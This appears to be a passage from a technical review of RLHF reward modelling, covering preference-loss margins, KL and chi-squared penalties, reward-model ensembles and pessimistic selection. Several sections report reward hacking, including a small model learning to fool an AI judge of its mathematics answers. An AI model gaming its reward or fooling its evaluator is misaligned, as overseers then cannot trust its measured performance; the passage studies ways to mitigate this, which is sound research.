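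### DPO, IPO and SLiC

No published experiment appears to have trained policies under a KL penalty against reward models that differ only in their margin. The nearest test of the loss's shape comes from methods that train the chatbot directly on preferences. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared three of them. With h for the gap in log-probability ratios, as before, the losses are

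- DPO: −log σ(βh)
- IPO: (βh − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − βh)

DPO has no margin. SLiC's hinge loss uses a margin of 1 as a minimum, and IPO uses the same margin as a target. For both, the margin corresponds to h = 1/β, which is 20 when β = 0.05.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. All three methods over-optimized, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. The policies with the loosest penalties often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

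DPO and SLiC performed similarly, which is some evidence that a floor-type margin does little additional harm, at least with the hinge loss. IPO was less prone to over-optimization, and showed little or none with the largest model. This fits the much narrower gaps that Xu and colleagues measured for IPO, and supports the view that a target margin is safer than a floor.

However, at the same β, IPO also ended up closer to the reference policy than the other two methods did. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against KL divergence but didn't train the three methods to matching divergences. Some of IPO's advantage may therefore come from staying closer to that policy, which a DPO user could also achieve by raising β.

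They also found that a policy's accuracy on preference pairs, judged by its implicit scores, barely predicted its win rate. They attribute this to the loss fixing only the gaps between the scores of responses in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two votes comparing the first two, one in favor of each. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy makes those two equally likely. A policy that splits its output evenly between them satisfies this, but so does one that almost always gives the third, which nobody has judged. No choice of margin for the labelled pair would rule this out. In a small simulation, all three losses led the policy to put substantial probability on such unseen responses.

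### KL penalties when the reward is wrong

Several papers from 2026 question how much a KL penalty can do about an inaccurate reward, whether or not the reward model was trained with a margin. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward first. The penalty reduces the damage by limiting how far the policy can move, but training still optimizes the policy for the wrong goal within that range. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that a policy can satisfy a KL penalty and still collapse onto a few high-scoring patterns.

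Ackermann and colleagues propose a different restraint. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in its score. To steer training away from such peaks, they maximize

average score − γ × (size of the gradient)²,

where the gradient measures how fast the average score changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In one run, a small Qwen model learned to fool an AI judge of its mathematics answers, and its true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew. With the new penalty this didn't happen. Across their experiments with reward models, AI judges and rule-based rewards, the penalty did better than a KL penalty.

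Score inflation has the opposite effect on this restraint. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the average score by c but the squared gradient by c², so wider gaps make the penalty relatively stronger. A developer who switched to a margin-trained reward model without retuning would therefore get a more cautious policy. However, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only errors at sharp peaks. If the reward model consistently exaggerates a mild preference across many responses, the result could be a broad, flat region that the penalty might do nothing about.

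### Chi-squared penalties

Another proposal also keeps the new policy near the reference policy but measures the distance with the chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π_ref over the new policy's responses, rather than the ratio's logarithm, and subtracts 1. It therefore increases much more than KL divergence when a rare response becomes common. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

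Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show why this matters for an inaccurate reward model. They bound the difference between the objective under the learned reward and the objective under the true reward. The KL penalty is the same in both objectives, so it cancels. What remains is at most

√(1 + χ²) × (typical error of the reward model on its training distribution),

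where the typical error is the root mean square and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's responses from that distribution. In the one-in-a-million example, the policy could suffer ten times the reward model's usual error despite a KL divergence close to zero. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller.

Developers often clip the log-ratios in the KL penalty to keep training stable. Clipping makes the penalty less noisy but adds an error that more data doesn't remove.

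Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned the idea into a training method called χPO. It penalizes the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. With z for the ratio π/π_ref, the best policy satisfies

β(z + log z) = score − a constant for each prompt.

Under a KL penalty alone, the left side is β log z, so z grows exponentially with the score. With the extra term, z grows roughly in proportion to the score. If the scores span a range R, no response can become more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 5 and β = 0.5, the limit is about 11 with the extra term and 22,000 without it. In training, χPO replaces log z with z + log z in DPO's loss and clips extreme values.

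The formula also shows how the stronger penalty affects the distortion caused by a margin. The table gives the calculated probability of the preferred response after training at β = 0.5, assuming all other responses to the prompt have equal scores.

| Preferred response | KL, m = 0 | KL, m = 3 | KL plus chi-squared, m = 0 | KL plus chi-squared, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% preference, starting at 50% | 69% | 99% | 60% | 95% |
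| 90% preference, starting at 0.1% | 7.5% | 96% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The stronger penalty nearly cancels the margin's effect on the rare response. With KL alone, the margin turns this occasional response into almost the only one the policy gives, but with the added term its probability stays below 1%. The added term hardly helps with the common response, because going from 50% to 95% less than doubles its probability. A chi-squared penalty therefore guards against inflated scores on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which are also those for which the reward model has the least data. It doesn't stop weak preferences among common responses from becoming strong ones. It also holds back rare responses that really are better, unless the developer lowers β.

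Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the same Reddit summarization task, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
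| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, a standard DPO setup, the two methods are too close to tell apart. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. Since dividing β by ten is equivalent to multiplying the scores by ten, the lower half of the table also shows roughly how each method would perform if all the scores were stretched tenfold. After one pass, DPO loses 41 points and χPO loses 6. A developer who doesn't know how inflated the scores are would be much safer with χPO, though these results come from one small model on one task.

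χPO's theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over to margins. It says that with enough data the policy will do about as well as any policy whose responses the preference data cover well. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training fits them with the plain loss, so that the errors in the score gaps shrink as the data grow. With a fixed margin, the gaps converge to the wrong values, and some error remains however much data the developer collects. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer the same guarantee if preferences can take any form.

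*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) offers the combined penalty as an option in a version of DPO that learns from quality ratings as well as preferences. Ratings indicate how strong each preference is. Neither a KL penalty nor a chi-squared penalty can recover that information once a margin has distorted it.

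## Whether ensembles and pessimism still work on distorted scores

Pessimism lowers a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, so both the scores and the uncertainty estimates need to be sensible. A margin can distort both. If every score is too large by the same factor, some pessimistic rules are unaffected and others need retuning. But a margin stretches scores unevenly, which is harder to handle because it can make a weak preference look both stronger and more certain. An ensemble won't reveal this distortion if all its members share the same margin.

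### Combining the scores of an ensemble

The spread of an ensemble's scores can measure uncertainty because the members should roughly agree on a response's score when the preference data largely determine it, and extrapolate differently when the data don't.

Ensemble members can score the same response very differently even when their training is nominally identical. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be meaningless, because adding a constant to all of a Bradley–Terry model's scores doesn't change its fit. Two members can therefore agree on every comparison and still score every response 5 points apart.

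Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed three rules for turning the members' scores into a single reward:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score minus λ times the variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the developer chooses λ. If even one member overrates a response, the response's average score rises and the policy can exploit this, so the average isn't conservative. The lowest score is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response.

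The lowest-score rule fails if the members' scores have different zero points. Suppose one member gives responses A and B scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 8 and 6. The lowest scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks B and the second member has no effect. If the developer first subtracts each member's average for the prompt, the scores become −0.5 and 0.5 for the first member and 1 and −1 for the second. The lowest scores are then −0.5 for A and −1 for B, so the rule picks A.

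### When every score is too large by the same factor

Suppose response A has an average score of 2 and a variance of 0.25, while response B has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.04. The table shows the results of two pessimistic rules, each with a weight of 1, before and after tripling every ensemble member's scores.

| Rule | A | B | A, tripled | B, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus variance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 3.75 | 4.14 |
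| Average minus standard deviation | 1.50 | 1.30 | 4.50 | 3.90 |

Tripling the scores multiplies the averages and standard deviations by 3 but the variances by 9, so the variance rule switches from A to B. The switch happens once the scaling factor passes about 2.4. The standard deviation rule picks A at any scale. So does the plain average, and so does the lowest score if the zero points match.

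Stretching the scores makes the variance rule more cautious but weakens a KL penalty. A developer who uses both and multiplies β by 3 to correct for tripled scores also has to divide λ by 3.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a formula that makes both corrections at once. They treat a response's reward as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a less favorable one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total of average reward and cost that the adversary can reach, which works out as

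−β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

With a very large β this is the average score, and with a β close to zero it is the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. So the three rules are versions of one formula, and λ should be 1/(2β). Multiplying both the scores and β by the same number then leaves every choice unchanged. In the example, λ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5. With tripled scores and β = 1.5, A wins again, by 5.25 to 4.38.

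If β stays fixed while the scores grow, the variance version can become far too pessimistic. For example, if eight members of a ten-member ensemble give a response a score of 3 and the other two give it 0, the average is 2.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −4.80 |

In the last row, the variance version gives −4.8, even though no ensemble member scored the response below 0. Multiplying the scores by ten at β = 1 would have the same effect, except that all the results would be ten times as large.

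Ensembles are also usually too small to measure the variance well. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in a five-member ensemble's variance estimate at about 71%. In their purely theoretical paper, they suggest that developers who tuned λ freely in earlier work may have been unknowingly compensating for miscalibrated uncertainty, and that calibration becomes essential if β fixes λ.

Banerjee and colleagues instead leave the score unchanged and multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its score, so the policy moves less toward responses with uncertain scores. Stretching the scores by a factor c multiplies this penalty by c², so the policy again becomes more cautious. In a simulation with three possible responses, this method reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. They also prove that their method is no more likely than an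 ordinary one to do worse than the starting policy, but the proof allows the new method to move less far from that policy, which by itself lowers the risk.

### When a margin stretches some gaps more than others

Depending on the loss, a shared margin may pull all the ensemble members to the same score gap, so that they agree even when they are wrong.

Two ensemble members that learned from different samples of the judges' votes score the same pair of responses. The table shows the average and standard deviation of their gaps, calculated from the earlier formula for the best gap, and how many standard deviations the average is above zero.

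| Preference rates the two members learned | Gap, m = 0 | Standard deviations above zero | Gap, m = 3 | Standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 0 ± 0.20 | 0 | 0 ± 1.55 | 0 |
| 55% and 65% | 0.41 ± 0.21 | 2.0 | 2.20 ± 0.65 | 3.4 |
| 88% and 92% | 2.22 ± 0.22 | 9.9 | 5.10 ± 0.25 | 20 |

The logistic margin loss doesn't reduce disagreement among the ensemble members. In the first row, where they disagree about which response is better, the margin widens their disagreement nearly eightfold, so a pessimistic rule becomes more cautious. In the other two rows, where they agree on the winner, the margin is dangerous because it widens the average gap by a larger factor than the disagreement, which makes the winner's lead look more certain. Subtracting three standard deviations from the average gap in the second row gives −0.22 without a margin and 0.25 with m = 3, so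 the same evidence passes the test only with the margin.

The standard deviation rule therefore works for a uniform stretch but not for a margin. A developer who knows m can correct this by converting each member's gaps with the margin link before combining them. In the second row, this recovers 55% and 65%, and therefore the undistorted average and standard deviation. Correcting only the combined gap would leave the standard deviation in the wrong units. As described earlier, the conversion is limited because the corrected gaps between several responses may not add up.

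The worry about false agreement fits the hinge loss better. The gap that minimizes it is exactly m for any majority short of unanimity, so members that learned rates of 55% and 65% both settle at m and show no disagreement. Members can also agree perfectly when both are wrong, if their samples happened to favor one response while a narrow majority of judges prefers the other.

A loss with a finite target, such as IPO's squared loss, preserves disagreement when labels conflict. But when each pair has only one label, every ensemble member that fits the label reaches the same gap, even if the label is wrong. The plain loss doesn't solve this, because the members' gaps keep growing at speeds that depend partly on the random start. The gaps may differ more, but the difference mostly reflects training speed, so a developer can learn little from it about whether the label was right.

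### Unfamiliar responses

Pessimism is mainly meant for responses unlike those in the preference data. No label directly sets the score gaps between such responses, but a margin can still affect them through the network's weights. Ensemble members that learned wide gaps might extrapolate more wildly and disagree more, or they might all extrapolate the same exaggerated preference and agree. Nobody seems to have tested which happens by training ensembles with and without a margin. *RewardUQ* compared methods without using margins, and it tested them on benchmark pairs, not the output of an optimized policy.

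In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked an ensemble's disagreement as a policy moved away from its starting point, though without a margin. They built ensembles from five sets of LoRA adapters on a shared language model. This takes little compute, but the members tend to be too similar, so they added a training term that favors adapters whose weights point in different directions.

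Both kinds of ensemble were used in training a policy to summarize Reddit posts. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose steeply as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50. This made it hard to use disagreement to tell good responses from those of over-optimized policies, which had KL divergences of roughly 50 to 100. With the diverse adapters, disagreement grew gradually throughout training and was a better warning sign of over-optimization.

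The diverse ensemble alone didn't prevent over-optimization. When the policy maximized the members' average score, the gold score still fell. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from that average eliminated the fall across four random seeds, and gave a higher gold score despite a lower learned score. The summarization models were small: the policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the reward model had 350 million. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can discourage good responses that are unusual.

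Their loss compares the members' average scores, so the labels constrain only the average gap. With a margin of 3, one member could settle at a gap of 1 and another at 5, since these average 3. A shared target therefore can't force the members to agree, but their disagreement then depends partly on the diversity term instead of on the evidence about the pair.

The paper also reports accuracy and ECE on held-out preferences.

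| Base model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 330 million parameters | Full fine-tuning | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| | Ordinary adapter ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| | Diverse adapter ensemble | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Full fine-tuning | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| | Ordinary adapter ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| | Diverse adapter ensemble | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The larger model's gain in accuracy is worthwhile. The high ECE figures are largely a product of how they were calculated. Zhai and colleagues rescale each model's gaps so that the largest one corresponds to 99% confidence. This removes any uniform stretch, so a margin could make the scores three times too wide without changing the ECE. Their formula, as printed, also has the flaw described earlier. It bins pairs by the labelled winner's lead, so accuracy is 100% where the winner is ahead and 0% where it is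 behind. If most of the rescaled gaps are small, confidence is close to 50% for most pairs, and the ECE is near 0.5 for almost any reward model.

### Errors that all the members share

Even a diverse ensemble can only reveal errors that differ between its members. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, but some forms survived because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the members share a bias, the trained policy converges to the best policy for the biased average.

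Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can hide. Suppose each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average has the variance

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

while the expected disagreement between the judges is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

These two always add up to σ². Errors that cancel in the average show up as disagreement, and the rest remain in the average undetected. In tests with real models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. In the equal-variance formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, so a third of the error variance would appear as disagreement and two thirds would remain in the average. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. But the estimate of 1.5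 may be too low because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge and, as they point out, noise in that judge looks exactly like an error that all the others share.

They also prove that analyzing the scores alone cannot identify a shared error. If every judge overrates a response by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better. Detecting the error requires an outside check, such as new human labels or a test that verifies the answer.

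A margin's distortion is a shared error of this kind. If every member trains with m = 3 on plenty of labels for a pair that splits 60 to 40, all their gaps will be close to the 2.32 found earlier instead of the calibrated 0.41. Averaging can't remove this distortion, and pessimism won't correct it because the members hardly disagree. Banerjee and colleagues' analysis excludes the problem by assuming that errors average zero and are independent across responses. With a margin, the errors are systematic and depend on how strongly judges prefer each response.

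Afrin and Shihab then compared rules for combining five judges. A small language model generated 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems, and each rule picked one answer per problem. They chose the best single judge and the size of the uncertainty penalty using other parts of the data.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Average | 10.0% |
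| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

The three ensemble rules' results differ by only one problem, and none of the rules was clearly better than the average. Averaging all five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 points compared with the typical single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answers. But the generator solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so this is a test of finding rare correct answers, and the result may not carry over to ordinary chatbot responses.

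Pessimism's poor results here agree with other evidence that disagreement within an ensemble predicts error poorly. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. Hahami and colleagues report that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging the scores if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

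### When earlier caution was followed by worse hacking

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning against an ensemble of three small reward models and compared the learned reward with accuracy on mathematics problems.

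| β in DPO | Cumulative hacking damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage is the total amount by which the learned reward exceeded accuracy, with each measured relative to its starting value. Both the damage and the ensemble's disagreement rose with β.

This is weak evidence for a general paradox. Three values fall in a given order by chance one time in six. The same β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. The measure of damage is also unstable. At the lowest β, the difference between the two relative rewards at one point reached about −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero. The damage figure counts only positive differences.

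The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues think that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, but their proof shows that the policy's entropy, a measure of this variety, rises with β. The measured entropies were almost the same in all three cases. Sahoo and colleagues also expected the more conservative policies' responses to be less similar to the reward models' training data, but they were slightly more similar.

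The experiment trained its policies to maximize the ensemble members' average score, so training never used the recorded disagreement between members. An ensemble used this way isn't pessimistic, however cautious the previous stage was. The disagreement also rose while the responses became more similar to the training data, so it can't simply measure unfamiliarity.

### Pessimistic best-of-N

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate the lower bound for pessimistic best-of-N without an ensemble. They fit a linear reward on top of a language model's fixed internal features and use statistical theory to calculate how precisely the preference data determine each score. They also estimate how reliable different groups of annotators are.

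They trained on 80% of 42,306 comparisons by people from many countries, then picked from up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. A separate reward model scored the chosen answers.

| N | Ordinary best-of-N | Pessimistic best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism improved scores by 0.7% to 2.2% at every N, though the paper gives no error bars for them. It didn't stop over-optimization, as the score fell by about 17% from N = 40 to N = 128 with either method.

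The paper proves that the method's shortfall from the best available response shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in the features and that preferences follow the sigmoid of the reward gap, multiplied by the annotator's reliability. It also assumes that training fits this model with the matching loss, which has no margin.

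A margin violates the last assumption. The table shows 95% intervals for the gap of a pair on which judges split 60 to 40, calculated with the standard formula for a Bradley–Terry model.

| Labels for the pair | Interval, m = 0 | Interval, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 | 1.63 to 3.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 | 2.25 to 2.39 |

With the margin, neither interval contains the calibrated gap of 0.41. The lower bound corresponds to a probability of 84% with 100 labels and 90% with 10,000, so more data makes the supposedly pessimistic estimate worse. Training with m = 3 also makes the standard formula's intervals about 40% too narrow. Correcting the width would help with 100 labels, but the interval would still be centered on the wrong value.

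Another kind of pessimistic selection makes the choice depend less on the scores, without estimating uncertainty. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds random noise to each score before picking the highest, mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. As the number of candidates grows, this approaches the best policy under a KL penalty, with the noise scale acting as β. With two responses whose scores differ by 1, noise of scale 1 picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. If the reward model stretches that difference to 3, the figure rises to 95%, so the selection loses much of its pessimism.

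Jain and colleagues build on a 2025 method by Huang, Block and colleagues, which picks a response with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. The method's guarantee, unlike that of plain best-of-N, doesn't get worse as N grows. But it depends on the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards, so exaggerated scores weaken it even if they rank every response correctly.

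### Pessimistic DPO

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) applies ensembles to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one set of adapters on each. A response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any ensemble member gives it, after the members are put on a common scale. A response that only one member favors therefore stays unlikely.

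An exact version samples a response from one member, then divides the lowest probability any member gives that response by the probability the sampling member gives it. The result is the chance of accepting the response. This takes longer when the members disagree, so the main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members one token at a time.

The researchers trained several chatbots on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the starting models. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and stabilized, even with only two or three ensemble members. On a Llama model, PEPO's best win rate was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for a version of DPO with added fine-tuning. On a Mistral model, the best rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, in the same order. The setup suits PEPO better than χPO, because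 χPO's guarantee requires responses from the reference policy, and other chatbots wrote the responses in UltraFeedback. Adding too many members lowered PEPO's performance on two models, since each member then had less data.

PEPO's guarantee covers any policy whose responses appear often enough in the preference data, even if the data doesn't cover bad responses. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that there are finitely many prompts and responses, each with its own adjustable probability. A real language model has far too many possible responses to adjust each one separately, and has to generalize between them. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, so widening the range from 3 to 5 multiplies it by about 7.

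The loss in PEPO changes the sigmoid in the opposite direction to a margin. Each member minimizes

−log σ(βh + λ),

where λ is positive and h is the gap in log-probability ratios, as before. This λ isn't the weight on the variance. It acts as a negative margin and makes the gaps narrower. With λ = 1, the sigmoid of the best gap for a 60% preference is 57%, compared with 67.5% for a margin of 1. In the theory, λ is larger for pairs with few comparisons. If a response won 6 comparisons out of 10, λ is 0.41, and if it won 600 out of 1,000, λ is 0.005. In practice the researchers treated λ as an ordinary setting and found that its value made little difference, so most of PEPO's advantage probably comes from the ensemble.

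A positive margin would undermine the first step of the proof, which shows that, with high probability, the ensemble does not overestimate a response's advantage. Taking the lowest estimate prevents overestimation when the members' errors are random, because at least one estimate is then likely to be too low. But with a margin of m = 3 and plenty of data, every member's estimated gap for a 60% preference is close to 2.32, so even the lowest is more than five times the true gap.
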